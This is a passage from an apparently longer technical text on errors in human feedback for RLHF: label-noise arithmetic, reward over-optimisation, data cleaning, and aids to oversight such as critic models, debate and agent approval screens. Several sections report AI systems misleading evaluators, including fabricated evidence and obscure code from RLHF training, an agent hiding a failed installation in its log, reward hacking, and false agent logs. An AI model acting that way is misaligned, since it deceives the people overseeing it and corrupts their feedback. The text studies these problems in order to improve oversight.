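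0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, but everyone has a 20% chance of picking the wrong one by mistake. A is then picked 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, where the second term comes from people who prefer B and pick A by mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that fits a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so the reward model still scores A higher than B, but by about 0.75 instead of 1.39.

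If a proportion e of all labels flip at random, the general rule is

share of labels for A − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (true share for A − 0.5)

The order of the answers therefore stays the same as long as e is below 50%, but the gaps between them shrink, and large gaps shrink most. Suppose 99.9% of people would prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one. The true gap is 6.9, so with a penalty weight τ of 1, the best policy makes the safe answer about 1,000 times as likely as the dangerous one if both were equally likely at the start. With 20% of labels flipped, the learned gap is 1.38, and the safe answer becomes only about four times as likely.

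Directional errors can change the order in which the reward model ranks answers. Suppose 60% of people truly prefer a short, correct answer to a long, wrong one, but 30% of raters always pick the longer answer. Only the other 70% judge the content, so the correct answer gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the labels. The learned reward gap is −0.32 instead of 0.41, and the reward model prefers the wrong answer. The order would reverse even if just over a sixth of raters had this habit.

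These errors are easy to miss in an overall average. When the correct answer is the longer one, its share of the same raters' labels rises to 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. If the correct answer is longer in half of all pairs, 57% of labels favour it overall, close to the true 60%, even though the reward model is learning to reward length. A team can detect this by calculating accuracy separately for pairs in which the correct answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.

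### What voting can repair

If three raters make independent errors and are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78

Voting helps much less when raters share their errors. The table compares independent errors with two kinds of shared error. In the middle column, all raters misjudge the same 20% of pairs, perhaps because nobody knows a crucial fact, and each rater judges the rest correctly 87.5% of the time. The last column uses the short, correct answer from the previous example.

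| Raters voting | Independent errors | 20% of pairs mislead everyone | 30% of raters always pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 42% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 38% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 31% |

In the middle column, adding votes cannot raise accuracy above 80%, but letting raters look up the missing fact could. In the last column, voting makes the labels worse because it strengthens the majority answer.

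Voting has a similar effect on real differences of opinion. If 80% of people prefer A to B, a majority vote of three people favours A about 90% of the time, and a reward model trained on the results learns a reward gap of 2.15 instead of 1.39. Training on the individual judgements would preserve the true proportions.

### How optimisation enlarges an error

Training a policy involves searching for answers that the reward model scores highly. Some answers score highly because they are good, others because the reward model overrates them, and a more thorough search finds more of both.

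Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out a simple case in which each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve:

real gain = gain in score × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(error)]

V again stands for variance. If the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of any gain in score is real, and if the two variances are equal, half is. Under these assumptions, optimisation wastes some effort but never makes the answers worse on average.

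In their experiments, the answers did get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. The researchers used most of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The proxies' errors must therefore have broken the assumptions of the simple case, probably in part because the policy's answers became less like those the proxies were trained on.

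The results followed simple curves. When the proxy picked the best of n answers, the gold score was

R = d × (α − β × d)

and with reinforcement learning it was

R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation erodes the gain. For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score in the best-of-n formula peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, close to the peak, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2, past the peak. Halving β would double both the peak score and the value of d at which it occurs.

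The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, so the labels in this experiment contained no mistakes, and over-optimisation can happen even with perfectly consistent feedback. A directional error in human feedback adds a problem that this kind of test can't detect. If the people who provide the gold standard also favour long answers, their approval may keep rising while accuracy falls.

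Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their settings.

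Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods skip the reward model but still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation. It is still hard to predict how far extra feedback would delay the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for their effect.

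### The measured effect of noisy labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model to provide the correct labels for pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot answers. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained a small model on them with DPO, and measured how often its outputs beat the ones it produced before this training.

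When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made the model worse at 50%, when the labels were random.

The steep fall at the end fits the (1 − 2e) rule. The number of labels needed to detect a preference grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². A team needs about 2.8 times as many labels when 20% are wrong as when all are correct, 25 times as many when 40% are wrong, and 100 times as many at 45%. Real datasets may be well into this range. The same study cites earlier work in which 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences on one test disagreed with the reference labels.

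Gao, Alon and Metzler tested three kinds of error: random label flips, flips that were more likely on close pairs, and errors added to the reward scores before the winner was chosen. All three did similar harm at the same rate, and they conclude that the rate of noise matters more than the type. But none of these errors consistently favoured a feature such as length or confidence, so the conclusion doesn't extend to errors that do. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model did not generally help, but removing labels that looked uncertain helped with some kinds of noise.

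The best evidence on directional errors in real data is still an experiment by Movva and colleagues. They reversed 1,000 LMArena votes that favored complying with toxic requests, which made a reward model far more accurate on safety.

More recent results show that training on disputed labels can leave a model worse than before. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, trained a Llama model on a part of HelpSteer2 collected to study disagreement between raters. Its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 36.9% to 35.0% with DPO and to 6.1% with SimPO, a related method that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. When they trained on another dataset, MultiPref, instead, DPO raised the win rate to 43.7%, while SimPO lowered it slightly to 36.1%. The datasets differ in more than their amount of disagreement, so these results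 don't isolate the effect of noise, but they do suggest that some training methods are much more fragile than others.

### Models that learn to convince

If raters approve wrong answers that sound right, training may lead the model to give more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote programs to solve hard problems.

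The reading model was trained with two different reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. There was too little human feedback on programs to train a reward model, so the programming model was rewarded when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem. A pilot study had found that people who check programs typically write two or three simple tests.

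For the evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
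|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. With the reward model made for the reading task, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They had not put in less effort, since they used all their time on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

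The reading model learned to produce more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more believable fabricated evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

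### Doubts about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for how plausible it sounded. In reruns, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

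The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason in writing before it answered. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but other details of the original set-up must also have contributed to its results.

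The replication covers only one of the three cases and does not repeat the human evaluation. The critics also found that the training program cut off about 30% of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun the programming experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of its result.

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that shortened inputs are common in practice and that withholding the passage imitates real conditions, in which raters don't have time to check a long source. The critics answer that the paper presented its set-up as standard practice and never mentioned either choice.

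The finding that people were worse at judging the trained models' outputs still stands, but the critique makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF has effects of this size. When neither the policy nor the judge can see the evidence, training can reward little except persuasion. Human raters without access to a source are in much the same position, so the experiment is still a useful warning about that case. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

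### Cleaning, curation and weighting

Three recent methods try to repair human feedback before or during training. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) cleaned HH-RLHF, the public dataset of comparisons that Sharma and colleagues used to study sycophancy. They checked each human label against the preferences of eight highly ranked reward models. None of the models agreed with the human label in 7% of pairs, and only one to three agreed in another 19%.

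To find out why, three annotators rejudged 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Many of the labels that all eight models rejected were mistakes. In one, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog. Pairs with partial agreement more often reflected differences in taste, or two bad answers. The cleaning rule based on these findings flips a label if no reward model agrees with it, removes low-agreement pairs from the part of the dataset about harm (where both answers were often bad), and keeps everything else.

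GPT-4o then compared a model trained on the cleaned data (HH-Clean) with one trained on the original data. The new model won or tied on 77 of 100 prompts. Counting ties as successes makes the improvement look larger than it is. Two equally good models that tied on 30% of prompts would each have a win-or-tie rate of 65%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI curation on a far larger scale. People carefully verified a small set of labels. AI judges then used these as examples to label similar pairs, concentrating on the kinds that the current reward model got wrong. Finally, an automatic filter extended the process to millions of public comparisons, and 26 million of 40 million pairs passed.

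The researchers tested one round of this process by scoring the resulting reward models on several benchmarks. Curation by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs at a later stage did not improve on the model they had started with.

The next experiment is the most useful for anyone planning to collect feedback, because it varied what the human raters had to work with.

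| What raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance on judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each group of labels covered different pairs, and models trained on these sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain may only reflect differences between the sets. The 3.2-point gain is much too large to explain that way, and it suggests that the value of human curation depends heavily on whether people have the means to check an answer.

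The third method, reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), comes from Huang and colleagues. It needs several judgements per pair and works in two stages:

1. The program guesses the true preference for each pair, estimates how often each rater matches those guesses, and uses the estimates to improve the guesses. It repeats this until the results settle, then drops any pair whose most likely verdict is a tie.
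2. During training, pairs on which reliable raters agree count for more.

The weight in the second stage is

weight = ½ × [tanh(s / λ) + 1], where s = 1 − H

H is the entropy of the vote in bits, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input increases from 0, and λ sets how sharply the weights differ. With five equally reliable raters and λ = 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 split 0.64 and a 3–2 split 0.51. The most disputed pairs therefore have more than half the weight of unanimous ones.

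For the Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. The win rate was 45.4% without the weighting and 42.5% without the reliability estimates, so most of the gain came from the first stage, which estimates rater reliability. That stage classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all raters counted equally. Results varied widely elsewhere. One Qwen model gained 7 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, but another fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard.

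Dropping the pairs on which raters said they were least confident raised the Llama model's Arena-Hard result to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's, though it slightly lowered the unadjusted AlpacaEval score. Asking raters how sure they are takes little effort, so dropping low-confidence pairs seems worth trying first.

### What counts as the truth

Every one of these methods needs a standard for deciding which labels are wrong.

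| Method | Standard of truth | Main measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| HH-Clean | The votes of eight reward models | Wins or ties on 77% of prompts, judged by GPT-4o |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Labels that people verified with tools | +3.2 points on reward-model benchmarks with the full checking procedure |
| RGPO | A preference inferred from raters' agreement | +2.9 points on Arena-Hard in one case, with smaller and larger changes in others |

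The gains were measured on different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. The standard used in Skywork-Reward-V2 is the strongest for factual questions, because people looked for evidence outside the answers. Agreement between reward models is weaker evidence than it seems. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data. The eight reward models whose votes were used to make HH-Clean came from an earlier version of that leaderboard, so their votes may be far from independent.

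For questions of taste or values, a label can depart from the standard without being a mistake. Yeh and colleagues deliberately kept most pairs of this kind, but their rule for flipping labels still affects some of them. They examined labels that both the eight reward models and most of their own annotators had rejected, and traced 64% to plain mistakes and 18% to subjective questions or to different criteria and thresholds. Flipping a label in the second group replaces one person's legitimate preference with its opposite. The largest version of Skywork-Reward-V2 also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Its average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, but some of the original labels may have been sincere minority preferences.

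RGPO can go further and treat a dissenter's vote for one response as evidence for the other. Suppose a rater picks B in 70% of the cases where the method estimates that A is better, and in 30% of those where it estimates that B is better. The method then treats this rater's vote for B as evidence for A, by odds of 7 to 3. This makes sense if the rater has misread the instructions, but not if the rater belongs to a group with different values. Huang and colleagues say that the inferred preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer. In their data, most raters had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the very low scores came mostly from people who had judged few pairs. Reversed votes are therefore probably rare, but the method still gives less weight to anyone who often disagrees with the majority.

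The tests would miss such a loss because they rely on AI judges or on benchmarks with one preferred answer per pair. A model that has lost minority views can therefore score higher than one that has kept them. A team can check for this by comparing the share of labels its filter removes or reverses for each topic and each group of raters. If the filter changes 5% of labels overall but 30% of one group's labels on questions about religion, people from that group should review a sample before the team trains on the filtered data. The team should also keep the original labels, because no one can tell from the filtered data alone which opinions were removed.

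## Helping people judge work they cannot easily check

Cleaning labels works only if somebody can tell which ones are wrong. Feedback can reward only what a rater can see and assess. When raters can't fully assess a model's work, training rewards work that looks good to them, and models can learn to convince people instead of being right.

Suppose a rater has to approve a large program that an agent has written, along with the agent's report on it. A serious fault could escape the rater for three reasons:

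- Missing expertise: the rater reads the faulty line but doesn't know that the encryption method in it is unsafe.
- Too little time: the rater could find the fault in a day but has 20 minutes.
- Hidden facts: the program failed a test, and the report leaves this out.

Raters may lack expertise, time or information, and each problem needs a different kind of help. An explanation can make up for missing expertise, and a list of suspicious lines saves time. But neither reveals a test result that isn't in the report, even to an expert rater with plenty of time.

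### When hiding an error pays

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened, a condition called partial observability. In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on the driver. The rater sees only the log. If the agent turns off error messages for the CUDA installation and the installation fails, the log looks as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

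The rater has to guess which of these happened, and judges the log by its expected value:

expected value = sum of P(explanation | log) × value of that explanation

Lang and colleagues compare hiding a failure with logging it. The driver alone is worth 1 point, a failed installation loses 5, and hiding the failure carries a further penalty, which we can set at 1. Suppose the rater sees a 20% chance that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure. The expected value is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. The last row of the table adds a repair to their example, in which the agent logs the error and then removes the broken package, losing 2 points for the delay.

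| What the agent did | Real value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the driver and stopped | 1 | −0.2 |
| Failed to install CUDA and hid the error | −5 | −0.2 |
| Failed and logged the error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed, logged the error and repaired the damage | −1 | −1 |

The reward model learns the values in the last column, so hiding a failure gets the highest reward of the three ways to deal with it, although it is the worst for the user. Repairing the failure gets a higher reward than hiding it only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above one third. For merely logging the error, that chance must be above five sixths. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the analysis already assumes an unlimited number.

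Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it when, compared with another policy, it makes raters overestimate its results more and gets higher scores from them, whether or not the model intends this. Making raters more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem, because they then also penalise an agent that sensibly stopped after installing the driver. This can lead to *overjustification*, in which the agent does something worse for the user to make its work visible. In another example, an agent prints a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that a silent installation succeeded. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any policy that earns the best possible feedback but isn't best for the user must show at least one of these faults.

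Training with an accurate model of the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. Real raters' beliefs are much harder to know, and some differences in value never affect what the rater sees, so no amount of feedback can reveal them. A more practical suggestion is to combine many quick judgements of partial evidence with a few slower ones based on all of it. For example, a team could inspect the complete record of one run in 50, which would also show how often runs with clean logs had actually failed.

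### Critiques written by a model

When the evidence is available but hard to assess, a second model can point out possible faults. This critic reads the question and the answer, quotes passages that look wrong and explains each objection. The rater checks the objections, discards the bad ones, adds any of their own and gives a verdict.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, reports an early test of showing raters a model's critiques of the answers they were judging. Raters who saw the critiques found more faults of every severity, with the largest increase in minor ones. They took only slightly longer and rated the answers lower. They edited 15.3% of the model critiques they used, which could mean that the critiques were good or that raters accepted them without much thought.

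*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. Raters who struggle to check code may also be unable to tell whether an obscure criticism of it is right. The researchers therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model, which they then used to train CriticGPT.

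CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. The researchers attributed the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

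Another test used ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, people who reviewed the answer with that critique lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference probably comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. The reviewers had also read the critique before they judged.

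CriticGPT's main drawback was that it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critiques deleted many of its comments but seldom added their own. Their finished critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false or trivial objections, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. The researchers didn't test whether the better critiques improved the model being trained, and they warn that critic models may introduce consistent biases of their own.

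### Faults found and false alarms

A critic that raises more objections finds more real faults and also more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance. They generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest

reward model score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus gives longer critiques, which miss less and invent more. They did not know which setting would be best for training.

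Whether a critic helps raters depends on how many outputs are faulty and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs contain a serious fault, and a critic catches 80% of faults but objects to 30% of sound outputs. For raters working alone, we can use figures from *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Experts who checked its assessments caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct assessments.

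| | Rater alone | Rater accepts every objection | Rater dismisses half of the false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 20 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Faults missed | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Sound outputs rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong verdicts | 19 | 28 | 16 |

A rater who accepts every objection catches 7 more faults than one working alone, but also rejects 16 more sound outputs. That is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting good work, which may be true for medical advice but probably isn't for style. A rater who dismisses half of the false objections makes fewer mistakes than one who accepts them all or one who works alone. But the advantage over working alone disappears if the rater also dismisses three of the 16 real faults.

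The problem is worse when faults are rare. If only 5 of the 100 outputs were faulty, this critic would flag 4 of those 5 and also 28 or 29 sound ones. A rater who has to go through that many false alarms to find four faults may start to ignore the critic altogether.

### When the rater defers to the helper

The middle column of the table describes a rater who defers to the critic. Raters also defer to the model whose work they are judging. The simplest test of any help is whether people using it do better than they would by accepting every answer.

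Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments with this test in mind. They used questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 before choosing between two answers. They were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept the model's answer every time.

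Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they were less inclined to follow the model and did better on questions it had got wrong. The better performance on those questions was found in an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and were asked to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written. Freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, no better than if they had accepted every answer. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

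An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse on factual questions. Part of the earlier success may have come from people answering questions themselves when they already knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy works less well as models learn more of what people know.

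The models in these experiments are old, but a newer study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result. It tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. When the model had low confidence, people were shown its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and 5.3 when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People had mostly learned to adopt correct suggestions, which helps them answer questions but doesn't help them much in finding the model's mistakes.

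Withholding the model's verdict can reduce over-reliance, but it may also remove the benefit of the AI's help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues gave fact-checkers several kinds of help. Those who saw an AI verdict with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence, relied on it too much. Showing only search results, or two opposing AI arguments, avoided this but didn't improve accuracy. The researchers suspect that people may have ignored these kinds of help.

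The most encouraging result comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Reviewers using an assistant that gave citations for its findings were 5.3 percentage points more accurate over 204 court cases and also faster, with no sign that they caught fewer problems. This result may not carry over to checking a model's answers. But citations let raters confirm a suggestion without having to trust it, so it is sensible to require them from critics too.

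### Splitting the task

When an output is hard to judge as a whole, a team can divide the work into questions that are easier to check. In 2021 researchers used this approach to collect human feedback on summaries of entire books. A person can check a chapter summary against the chapter, then the book summary against the chapter summaries, without reading the whole book.

Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the model does the splitting:

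1. The model divides a question into parts, answers each and states its confidence.
2. A person sees all the parts and answers those on which the model's confidence is below 0.8. They may also change the others.
3. The model combines the answers into one.

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on questions that required searching for facts. These figures are imprecise because they come from at most about 30 questions of each kind. Accuracy did not change on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts focused on what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively.

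When a task is split into parts and people check each one, someone still has to judge how the parts combine. Every chapter summary can be accurate while the overall summary gives a false impression, and every file in a program can look fine while two of them don't work together. Choosing the parts for human review by the model's confidence alone also seems risky, because the person never sees the model's confident mistakes. Checking a random sample of the high-confidence parts would show how common such mistakes are.

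### Debate between two models

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge who may know less than either picks the winner. In training, the winner earns the reward. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. For the bicarbonate question, one debater might defend giving the full 780 mEq, and the other would point out that correcting the acidity so fast is dangerous. The judge then has to decide whether that specific claim is right, which is easier than working out the dose.

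The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The setup resembles ordinary feedback, in which a person judges one persuasive answer.

Short debates in 2022 failed to improve judges' accuracy on questions about stories they couldn't read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where only the debaters could read the source text. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, reports that human judges were 88% accurate after a debate and 60% accurate without one. Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Selecting arguments for persuasiveness made judges more accurate with debate but less accurate with consultancy,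 because the consultants became especially convincing when they were wrong.

Debate has a particular advantage when the text is hidden from the judge, because the debaters supply facts that the judge has no other way to get. In later experiments, AI judges that had the same information as the debaters did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges weren't experts, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two specific claims before and after reading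 the debate.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements with debate were statistically significant, but they look larger than they are because these judges started below 50%. Judges who ignored their opinions and guessed at random would also have risen from 41% to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and in a group that size a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. The results show that debate can shift people away from false beliefs, but a reward based on one such judge would often be wrong.

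Voting probably helped because some of the judges' errors cancel. Discussion did not help, as the accuracy of groups who talked after the debate went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence ratings were more useful. Keeping only judgements that people rated at least 75 out of 100 for confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. A team could therefore collect several independent votes after each debate and drop the uncertain ones before training.

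Debate has also begun to show benefits in training with AI judges. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate reduces a model's exploitation of flaws in its reward, compared with ordinary AI feedback. They also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. Debate cannot make up for every gap in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method's success fell as the model became stronger.

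### Judging after the consequences

People sometimes can't judge an answer well because its results haven't happened yet. A shopper who asks a chatbot for a quiet dishwasher may give a confident recommendation a thumbs-up, then find out a week later that the machine is loud. The rating reflected what the shopper expected, so a chatbot trained on such ratings can score well by making people too optimistic.

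*RLHS* (2025) describes a way to ask for feedback later without making training wait for real events:

1. The user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying an item.
2. A model simulates the outcome, including whether the item meets the user's needs.
3. The user, or another model standing in for the user, sees the outcome and rates the conversation.

Misleading the user about the product should then no longer raise the rating, because the user finds out before giving it. The rater doesn't need to be an expert on dishwashers.

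The simulation has to include the fact that matters, though. If it leaves out noise, the shopper will still reward the bad advice. Real outcomes avoid this problem, but they arrive slowly and can have other causes. For example, good medical advice is sometimes followed by a bad result. The method suits decisions whose results appear soon and are easy to recognise. The customers in Kongsilp's study, who thanked an agent for changes it hadn't made, could have given useful feedback if they had first seen their actual bookings.

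### Approving and correcting agents at work

People who supervise a working agent face all three obstacles at once. They may not understand a command, they have other things to do, and much of the agent's work happens out of sight. The feedback they can usefully give depends on what the agent's interface shows them.

| What the person sees | What the person can judge |
|---|---|
| "Allow this action?" | Almost nothing |
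| The command | Whether it looks familiar |
| The proposed changes to each file | Whether those changes are right |
| The whole plan | Whether the approach fits the request, but not how the agent will carry it out |
| The expected result and whether it can be undone | Whether the risk is acceptable |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

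A step that looks harmless can also complete a harmful series of actions. An agent might read a customer list, compress it and then ask to upload a file. The upload request reveals little by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links the current request to the earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

People can still miss errors when they have a fuller record of the work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that operates a web browser and shows each step with summaries and screenshots. In the first of three studies, each with 12 people, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the log showed three items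 in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log.

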